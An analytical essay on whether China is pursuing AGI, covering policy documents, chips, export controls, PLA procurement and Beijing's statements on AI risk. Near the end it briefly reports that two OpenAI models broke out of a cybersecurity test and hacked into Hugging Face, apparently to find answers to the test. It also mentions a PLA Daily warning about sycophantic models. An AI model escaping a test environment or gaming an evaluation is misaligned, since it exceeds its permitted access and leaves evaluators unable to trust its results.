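These executives all have something to sell. Wu sells cloud computing, and the head of Z.ai described his path to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. "AGI" is also a fashionable word in China, and Shanghai has an AGI Bar. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined an online guide called "Way to AGI", run by a community that claims 8 million members. Only two of the guide's hundreds of documents discussed AGI as a concept, and many of the others explained how to make money from chatbots.

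The laboratories' actions are better evidence than their words, and the two don't always match. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of AI agents at work back into training. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, and the institute described its work in the language of AI Plus. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating programming is useful to a software company whatever it believes about AGI, so a laboratory could make substantial progress towards self-improving AI without making it a goal.

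### AGI through robots

Some Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through robots, and Qian pieces together from their statements how this would work. A model first learns to handle language, images and sound, then to predict how the world will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, the result goes back into training, and the cycle repeats. Wu argues that a model trained only on existing data can't go beyond what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this field at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, thinks AI will learn first from conversations with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the real one.

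Chinese researchers disagree about how central robots are to AGI. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in them, and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, considers them crucial but expects large models to remain the core of AI. But the idea that AGI must interact with the physical world has reached China's top leaders. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, the engineering professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must be able to sense its physical and social surroundings, respond to them and adapt as they change.

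Spreading AI through the economy is not evidence that China has no interest in AGI. If Chinese officials share Zheng's view, humanoid robots in a Chinese warehouse could be part of a search for AGI as well as the industrial policy that an American analyst would probably see in them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes developers in the city of Wuhan who hope that AGI will emerge from using AI in every kind of human activity.

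State support for robotics isn't evidence of a hidden AGI programme either. Qian thinks the state is probably backing robots because it worries about China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce, and that scientists who want AGI describe their research in terms of the state's goals to win its support. The shortage of chips may also make Chinese researchers readier to believe that robotics is the way to AGI, because the software route would favour the Americans.

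### AGI in official documents

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 in a list of research topics. The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and dates China's official interest in AGI from it. A translation of the full plan has "common AI data models and theories", which sounds much less ambitious. Jamestown also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning, generalising only means performing well on data not used in training, which nearly every researcher wants. A passage that Jamestown doesn't cite would support its argument better. It calls for combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", though this was one research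 topic among dozens.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo published its usual summary of a meeting on the economy. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates part of one sentence as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The same sentence called for attention to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that no Politburo statement had used the term "general artificial intelligence" before. Within weeks, the city of Beijing announced subsidised computing and shared data for companies building large models. City officials evidently took the Politburo to mean that China should have its own ChatGPT.

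Two years later the Politburo held its study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said China should "be strongly oriented toward applications" and master high-end chips and basic software. The summary doesn't mention AGI. Jamestown nevertheless sees a tacit endorsement of it, partly because Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" (赢得优势) in AI. But Johnston found officials using the same phrase about city planning and lazy young Party members, so it is very weak evidence of a plan for AGI. An anonymous analysis in ChinaTalk concluded that Xi gave AGI no particular emphasis, and noted that applications were much more prominent than at the Politburo's only previous session on AI, in 2018. But it added that Xi wanted to plan computing resources and share data nationally, as a push for AGI would require.

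AI Plus followed in August 2025, when the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70 percent "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan is for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of these targets is about AGI. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, calls them aspirations. They are meant to guide officials and companies, and nobody is likely to lose a job for narrowly missing one. The document also supports research on new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so AI Plus isn't purely about adoption.

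The five-year plan of March 2026 finally named AGI, telling officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (Qian's translation). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. But AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out. The government's annual work report, published the same month, didn't mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another of DigiChina's contributors, infers that Beijing regards AGI as a worthwhile long-term subject for researchers but not an urgent one.

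Beijing's wording on AGI has been inconsistent. The term appeared in 2023, was missing from the study session in 2025, and in March 2026 appeared in one major document but not in another. Jamestown, writing before the five-year plan came out, saw a steadier progression, a "clear throughline" in which AGI moved from an implicit aim to an explicit goal.

### What the Chinese term means

Costigan thinks 通用人工智能 should be translated as "general-purpose AI". On her reading, "general" refers to the range of jobs a tool can do, whereas American definitions of AGI usually refer to human-like intelligence.

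CSET analysts William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo of *The Diplomat* that this distinction is a myth. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

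They are probably right about researchers, but a politician may use a scientific term more loosely than the scientist who coined it. In 2023 the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, explained the Politburo's phrase as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Some readers would apply that description to a good chatbot, while others would reserve it for a machine as capable as a person.

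In the 2026 plan, the sentence about AGI (通用人工智能) comes just before one about "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). If the first term meant only general-purpose AI, the planners would have been telling officials to explore paths towards something that they treated in the next sentence as already existing. Qian therefore thinks that readers could safely assume in 2017 that Beijing meant general-purpose AI, but no longer can. Even so, a planner who wants AGI may be imagining a very capable robot workforce in 2040 rather than a superintelligence in 2028.

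### The case against a Chinese race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the sceptical case in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They thought that the leadership wanted AI mainly to help the economy move beyond cheap exports, and that American companies were racing each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win".

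Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees that AGI is not the main contest in China. It describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper to run, to get people around the world to use them, and to build them into cars, phones and robots.

Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan says AI is "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most. But he says that while Americans immediately ask whether each new result means AGI is close, China's leaders don't have AGI in mind as the end point.

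Some Chinese writers describe the contrast in similar terms. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman. Di often talks to officials at the NDRC and other ministries, so his essay is decent evidence of what people near the government are saying. He attributes the difference to a deep-rooted Chinese disbelief in gods. That doesn't account for Liang and Wu, who are also Chinese, and a shortage of chips would explain the same behaviour without any theory about the Chinese character.

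The sceptics describe what China has been doing, and that could change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if people come to believe that a race is under way.

### The case that AGI is central

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI and practical uses of AI are "two inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Practical uses bring growth and political support, while frontier breakthroughs make China less dependent on others and could lead to AGI.

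Its best evidence is about institutions. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the institute for general AI that Zhu Songchun directs. The city's measures of May 2023 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The province of Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies to winning projects. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre, and in April 2025 Shanghai started a programme that divided AGI into subfields. These bodies had money to spend and considered AGI a respectable use of it. They all acted before the sentence in the five-year plan appeared, so they can't have copied it.

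Some of this was ordinary industrial promotion under a fashionable name. Anhui's national competition was for applications of general AI, and Inner Mongolia paired a similar one with a centre for combining AI with industry. City officials who wanted to attract technology companies had reason to use the term whether or not they expected anyone to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

Jamestown is right that the two aims can support each other, since customers' payments fund the next model and their usage produces data. But the aims also compete for chips, because a chip running a hospital's chatbot can't train a frontier model at the same time. The disagreement between Jamestown and the sceptics therefore matters most when chips are scarce.

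### What would count as disproof

Until March 2026, sceptics could also cite the absence of AGI from China's five-year plans, which would surely mention it if Beijing were racing to build it. The plans now do mention AGI, and how much this matters depends on how strong the sceptics' evidence was in the first place.

Nobody can consistently treat the silence about AGI as important and the new sentence as trivial. Suppose an analyst had expected a racing government to name AGI in its plan 90 percent of the time, and any other government to do so 10 percent of the time. The silence would have divided the analyst's odds of a race by nine, and the new sentence should multiply them by nine. With chances of 60 and 40 percent, the silence would have cut the odds by only a third, and the sentence should raise them by half. The second pair seems more realistic because Chinese five-year plans mention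 so many technologies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke relied more on the lack of a target or a large project than on Beijing's silence about AGI, and half a sentence about exploring it is neither. By their own reasoning, their description of China would be wrong if Beijing set a date for AGI, gave it a large budget of its own, or created a body that could move chips from one company to another.

Jamestown's claim is harder to refute because, if adoption is one pillar of the AGI strategy, a new policy for factories supports the claim as much as a new policy for research does. But in 2025 Jamestown predicted that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing, the use of agents and what models can do. The clause about AGI sets no target. If the plan runs to 2030 without such a target, and factories and ministries get chips while the best laboratories go short of them, Jamestown ought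 to conclude that AGI was not central.

Chorzempa's claim is about companies, so government documents can't prove or disprove it. The claim would look doubtful if Chinese laboratories got plenty of chips and used nearly all of them to serve customers.

### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average for the four American companies, though Alibaba has since said it will spend more.

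State support narrows the gap, but its total is hard to calculate. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in extra subsidies for chipmakers. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, says energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. Banks are also lending more to technology companies. Much of this money would help in pursuing AGI, but it would be just as useful to a government that only wanted to stop depending on Nvidia.

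Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because companies can't buy chips that nobody will sell them. American export controls have kept Nvidia's best products out of China, and Huawei's Ascend 910C does about a third as many calculations per second as one Nvidia chip in a GB200 system. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones.

How Beijing allocates the chips it has is more revealing. By 2025 Huawei had obtained enough processor parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make roughly a million of these chips, which together would have had about the computing power of 350,000 of Nvidia's. That is not far short of the 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia chips due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. A government determined to reach AGI first could have tried to gather most of Huawei's chips in one place for a single laboratory and made everyone else wait. This would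 have been expensive and technically difficult, and there is no public sign that Beijing tried it.

The new five-year plan does call for a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, explains in DigiChina's collection that the network is supposed to send work to idle data centres. The plan also aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized firms. Pooling scarce chips in one programme was the strongest evidence in the invented example of a crash programme for AGI, but such a programme would reserve the chips for a few users, whereas Beijing is pooling them so that more people can use them. The same network could later give one project priority, and the plan mentions exploring very large clusters, which are particularly useful for training big models. An analyst who wants early warning of such a change could try to find out whose work gets priority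 on the network.

When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that could have eased the shortage, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. It is hard to see why a government sprinting for AGI would turn away the chips it most needed. If, for illustration, such a government would do this 20 percent of the time and any other government 60 percent of the time, an analyst who had put the chance of a sprint at 25 percent should lower it to 10 percent.

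The import limits are weaker evidence of Beijing's long-term intentions. A government that expected to compete for AGI over fifteen years might accept fewer chips now so that Washington could not cut it off later. Arcesati also describes a compromise in which China allows some foreign chips for the most advanced work while Huawei catches up, which would partly protect the best laboratories from the limits.

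China's behaviour so far looks more like an effort to stay close behind the Americans than a sprint to overtake them. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can let American companies deal with the hard problems of safety and security and then build on that work. Following is also cheaper. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, although DeepSeek probably had far less computing power. Chinese laboratories may have kept up partly by training their models on the output of American ones, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alleged, but Chinese engineers have also made real improvements in efficiency. China could still want AGI and be letting American companies pay to find out how to build it.

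### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

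Governments restrict exports of things they consider valuable, so the draft suggests that Beijing sees more strategic value in AI than it used to, but it doesn't show that Beijing is pursuing AGI. In 2020 China put recommendation algorithms on its export control list while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, and nobody thought those algorithms would lead to superintelligence. The new controls could likewise protect Chinese companies from foreign competitors or give Beijing something to trade for American chips.

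Beijing's treatment of open-source models is better evidence. Most of China's leading laboratories let anyone download their models, and they publish technical reports on how they built them. Physicists working on the Chinese atomic bomb could not share their work this way. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, it would have a strong reason to stop its laboratories from giving their work away. Instead, in October 2026 it proposed to make sharing easier. But openness suits a country that is behind, since it wins users and goodwill and reveals little that the leader doesn't already know. If Chinese models pulled ahead and Beijing still let anyone download them, that would be much stronger evidence that it wasn't trying to win a race. Ordering DeepSeek to stop publishing would suggest that it was.

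## Military AI and the evidence of Chinese military writing

DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can download them, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has asked suppliers to install them. The PLA also publishes thousands of purchase notices, and its officers often write about how AI will change war. Foreign analysts use this material to judge how China would fight with AI, and some use it to judge what Beijing wants from AI in general.

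### Intelligentized warfare

PLA writers describe three overlapping stages of modernisation. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, summarised them as mechanization (fielding modern equipment), informatization (linking the equipment to networks such as GPS) and intelligentization (adding AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies). Intelligentized warfare is how the PLA expects to fight in the third stage. PLA theorists picture an enemy force as a system that depends on its sensors, communications and command posts. AI would sift data from satellites, drones and ships, identify the parts whose loss would paralyse the rest, and help commanders strike them before the enemy could respond.

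*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on the concept and deliberately keeps the term vague. Researchers therefore have to piece together the details from documents that vary widely in authority.

The military strategic guidelines rank highest. They are China's actual military strategy, and the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body through which Xi commands the armed forces, has kept recent versions secret, so outsiders learn of changes indirectly. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, report that the Pentagon detected the latest change, in 2019, from a speech in which Xi told the PLA to implement the guideline "for the new era". In the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy*, Fravel counts only three guidelines, those of 1956, 1980 and 1993, as major changes. He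 thinks a change is most likely when the CMC sees a new threat or decides that the form of war has shifted. A guideline stating that AI had changed the form of war would be strong evidence of what the leadership expects, because the PLA plans its forces around the guidelines.

Teaching texts, such as the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers, rank below the guidelines. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, by Joel Wuthnow, compares the 2020 edition with the one before it. Wuthnow says the book is not doctrine, though its writers probably had access to secret documents. He found many more references to intelligentization but no fundamental rethinking of strategy. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, read the same edition as "a decisive doctrinal turn". The text offers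 some support for both readings. Its postscript describes a trend from informatized to intelligentized war, but the chapter on war planning still discusses "informationized local wars" whose intelligentized features are "becoming steadily more apparent". A textbook can show what China's future commanders learn to expect, but not what Xi would order them to do.

Individual officers' essays have the least authority, even when the officer is eminent. In one *PLA Daily* essay, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University consider how AGI would change war. The translator's introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* stresses that Hu was a major general who designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game, and that Xi personally signed an order honouring him. Hu's reputation makes it likely that other officers read him, but it doesn't show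 that the CMC agrees with him.

### What the PLA is buying

Purchases are better evidence than essays because they cost money. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020, and two newer CSET studies cover 2023 and 2024.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded. About three-quarters of the notices listed a price, and these contracts totaled $535.5 million, an average of roughly $256,000 each. That total is less than a thousandth of the budget of China's armed forces, which spend several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of awards was about a fifth higher in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023.

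State-owned defence groups' contracts were the most valuable, averaging about $747,000, and one group, China Electronics Technology, won 90. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. Their contracts averaged $170,000. Civilian universities won contracts too, including Tsinghua, which sold software to the PLA for testing how drones pick out targets.

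*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from the PLA to suppliers. Many were for ways to find ships and submarines or to track satellites, areas in which the United States has an advantage. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, a library of material for making fake videos, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, and budgets were small, which suggests that the PLA is trying many things and expects some to fail.

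These studies leave out every secret contract, and the requests include no major weapons systems. A request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working product or that a unit used it. The researchers also defined "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual reality, robotics and data collection. The requests have since disappeared from the internet and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the interpretation.

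CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) presents the contracting records as a way to assess "what China is going to do", but they are better evidence of what the PLA wants to be able to do. The PLA would want to find American submarines whether it was planning to invade Taiwan or preparing to defend China's coast. The records are also weak evidence about AGI. Thousands of small contracts with short deadlines do not resemble the programme that built the atomic bomb, but a secret AGI programme would not appear in records of open bidding.

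### Military-civil fusion

The civilian suppliers are part of a policy called military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a priority. It is meant to give the PLA civilian technology and make state-owned defence companies compete, which is closer to the reverse of Deng's purpose. Officials have used the term less in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

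The policy works mainly through plans, subsidies and procurement rules, and it does not require every company to work for the PLA. However, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. A company that objected to such an order could not expect a Chinese court to protect it.

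Some American officials concluded that every Chinese technology company is in effect an arm of the PLA. Ford, who had written about the realist "bones" of China's strategic culture before joining the State Department, argued in 2019 that companies such as Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba had no meaningful ability to refuse the Party. Two American researchers, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, warned in 2021 against treating military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact when it was still an aspiration. They argued that Beijing needed the policy because its defence and civilian sectors were so poorly connected.

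Ford was describing what the Party could make a company do, while Kania and Laskai were describing what usually happens, so both can be right. The contracts suggest that the PLA normally gets civilian technology by paying for it. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for the contracts in the CSET study, which they would have had no reason to do if the PLA could take what it wanted. Suppliers still face barriers. For example, many requests are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes start-ups. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy brought in the new suppliers or whether China just has many more technology companies than before.

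The PLA has sought AI models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, but this doesn't show that the companies helped it. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. One PLA notice, from July 2026, specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, where it was to support "intelligent attack". An earlier one called for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a military network with no internet connection. Anyone can download these models without the developers' help. Airbnb, for example, runs Alibaba's models and says it has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and nobody takes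 this to mean that those companies work for the PLA.

The committees had more direct evidence about Z.ai. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a channel to Z.ai, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. This evidence is about one company and can't support a claim about all of them.

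### Doubts within the PLA

Chinese military experts are less confident about AI than the purchase notices might suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. They worried that the PLA managed its data badly, tested its systems too little and might lose its communications in heavy fighting. Many thought AI was not yet trustworthy enough for war and feared it would hit their own troops, kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

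The PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has published similar warnings. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper printed in 2023. Some of the articles pointed out that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, whereas battlefield data is unlabelled, incomplete and full of the enemy's deceptions. In June 2026, the newspaper warned about models that alter the facts to suit their users, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

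Xi's purges may make the data worse. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that only two of the CMC's seven members were left by August 2026, and that in October the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that an officer who has watched his superiors disappear will exaggerate his unit's readiness, and that a system designed to advise commanders will then learn from his false reports. Systems that rely on sonar or satellite images would be affected much less. Lim searched some 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles on AI, command and Party control. Many discussed bad data, and the newspaper used the term "data fabrication" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025, but none of the articles linked the problem to the purges. Lim accepts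 that this doesn't show whether officers have missed the link or are afraid to mention it.

People who express doubts about AI don't always want to slow down. An engineer who complains about poor data may be asking for a bigger budget. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts often cited the American lead as a reason to speed up research.

Whether China's leaders trust machines more than their own officers is also disputed. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI advice partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but *PLA Daily* keeps insisting that commanders are irreplaceable. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. Officers have an obvious interest in this position because it protects their authority, and their leaders may not share it.

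### Quoting one newspaper for alarm or comfort

Accurate quotations from the articles in Takagi's survey could support either an alarming or a reassuring account of Chinese thinking. One article foresees AI's role growing in three phases until it dominates battlefield decisions, and another predicts a time when only AI will be able to defeat AI. Others argue that humans will remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future, or that a human must stay in the loop because AI has no morality or empathy. All of these articles appeared in the same newspaper in the same year.

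On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article that produced reassuring headlines abroad, such as The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). DT Next reported that the same article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". This could mean that people stay in charge, or that an officer plans an attack and a drone decides whom to shoot.

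An officer could often believe both the alarming and the reassuring passages, because the alarming ones tend to be about the distant future and the reassuring ones about AI as it is now. Counting articles gives some protection against selective quotation, but the 153 articles in Lim's count were only about 6 percent of those that mentioned AI in 2025. The other 94 percent were not calls for machines to take command, and most probably did not discuss the question.

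### Testing one inference

A PLA officer's essay proposing AI for command decisions would not by itself show that Beijing will let machines decide whom to kill.

| What else must be true | Evidence that would show it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The officer wants AI to make decisions, not just give advice | The full Chinese text | *PLA Daily* usually describes AI as an assistant |
| The leadership agrees | A guideline, regulation or order | *PLA Daily* gives commanders the final decision |
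| The PLA has a system that can attack without approval | Specifications and test results | Most public requests about targeting are for finding and tracking targets |
| Commanders trust the system | Exercises and training manuals | Many Chinese experts have doubts |
| Orders allow it to kill without approval | Rules for the use of force in war | Secret |

The essay itself hardly changes the odds that Beijing planned to delegate military decisions to AI. *PLA Daily* printed 40 articles about AI and military decisions in 2023 alone, so such an essay would almost certainly have appeared either way.

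Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that scientists at the National Defense University had built a virtual commander modelled on human ones. They confined the program to a laboratory, and according to CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, they built it because the PLA has too few senior commanders to take part in all its simulations. People remained in command at real headquarters, so the project does not show that China is handing command to machines, as Chen's headline might suggest.

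The commentator's conclusion could still be correct, for reasons that have little to do with essays about command. If an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, the drone must either give up its attack or choose a target by itself. CSET suggested in its 2020 procurement study that the PLA might adopt systems that can operate with little or no human control, to make up for its weak networks. The number of aircraft also creates pressure to delegate, because one officer in charge of 80 could not examine every target in a fast battle, even if the rules required the officer's approval for each strike. The best evidence of delegation would therefore be technical, such as whether new Chinese drones keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators.

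Official promises are also weak evidence of China's intentions. BusinessWorld reports that Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed themselves to human control of weapons. But in 2018 China gave a United Nations meeting a very narrow description of the autonomous weapons it found unacceptable. One listed feature was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the description might not cover a drone with an off switch. Anyone who concludes from *PLA Daily* that China will always keep a human in control skips most of the steps that the alarmed commentator skips.

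### Human control of nuclear weapons

China has made one much more specific promise. On 16 November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it.

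Xi probably gave up little by agreeing to the statement. He has removed most of the generals he appointed to the CMC in 2022, and a leader so anxious about control is unlikely to want a machine to launch nuclear weapons for him. He could have agreed to the statement whatever else he planned to do with military AI.

The statement also doesn't restrict the use of AI in early warning, intelligence or planning, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons. A president would still make the decision, but might have only a few minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system, and that warning could be false.

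The United States and China seem to have done little jointly to carry it out. In December 2024 the US Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The statement binds only the American side, and only loosely. The two governments do not appear to have agreed on what "human control" means or how either could check that the other was keeping its word. They could begin by telling each other which parts of their warning and command systems use AI, but that might also show a rival where to attack. Japan hid its war plan from Russia in 1904 for much the same reason.

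## AI risk, and whether Beijing would accept limits

Xi and Biden gave up very little when they promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. An agreement to slow the most advanced AI would demand a real sacrifice, and many people in the American AI industry are sure that Beijing would never make it. Thompson often hears them reason like this:

1. America must slow its AI development, or it may build a machine that nobody can control.
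2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

### The argument from Chinese refusal

Together, the three premises imply that America must do something it can't, so anyone who believes all of them should expect a disaster. But people usually offer the argument as a reason to keep going.

America could slow down somewhat even if China didn't. American companies are ahead, and Amodei thinks they can slow down only as far as their lead allows, which still leaves them some room. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier American case for racing, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because companies in a close race would have no time for caution. If so, a country several months ahead could use some of that time for safety without waiting for anyone else.

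China almost certainly won't slow down AI development while the United States speeds ahead. But the argument that the United States shouldn't slow down because China won't depends on a stronger claim, that China wouldn't slow down even if the United States did. Nobody can settle that by looking at what China is doing now, while the United States is still speeding ahead.

In Kydd's game, neither a hostile nor a benign state wants to cooperate with a partner that is sure to cheat. While the United States is racing, either kind of Chinese government would race too. Chinese laboratories would therefore be about as likely to train models as fast as their chips allow under a benign government as under a hostile one, which means that observing this behavior has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

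A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed and quote Trump in support. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump came out against worldwide rules for AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. His statement doesn't show what he would do if Xi offered him a deal, either.

### What Beijing said about risk in 2026

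On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked the audience, among other questions, how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four proposals, starting with openness and innovation, followed by awareness of risk, respect between civilisations, and better global governance. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), says that AI should be a tool people can trust, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, but not for slower development.

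A week later the website of *Qiushi* published a commentary on an actual accident. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to find material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI is never the remedy. Zhong also criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

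Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the longest list of dangers in an essay published on 13 September. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) notes that the essay appeared in an outlet of the CAC and borrowed phrases from Xi's July speech. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. His greatest concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability, and his second was cyberthreats. He did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

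Chen's essay is good evidence of what his ministry worries about, because he wrote it under his own name about his own job. It is weaker evidence of how the Politburo ranks the same dangers, because a security minister has an interest in describing a new technology as a security problem.

The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering" at about the same time. Yet the authorities let the Chinese public read about such fears. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a *Global Times* report from that week about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, which Guangming Online, another state outlet, reposted.

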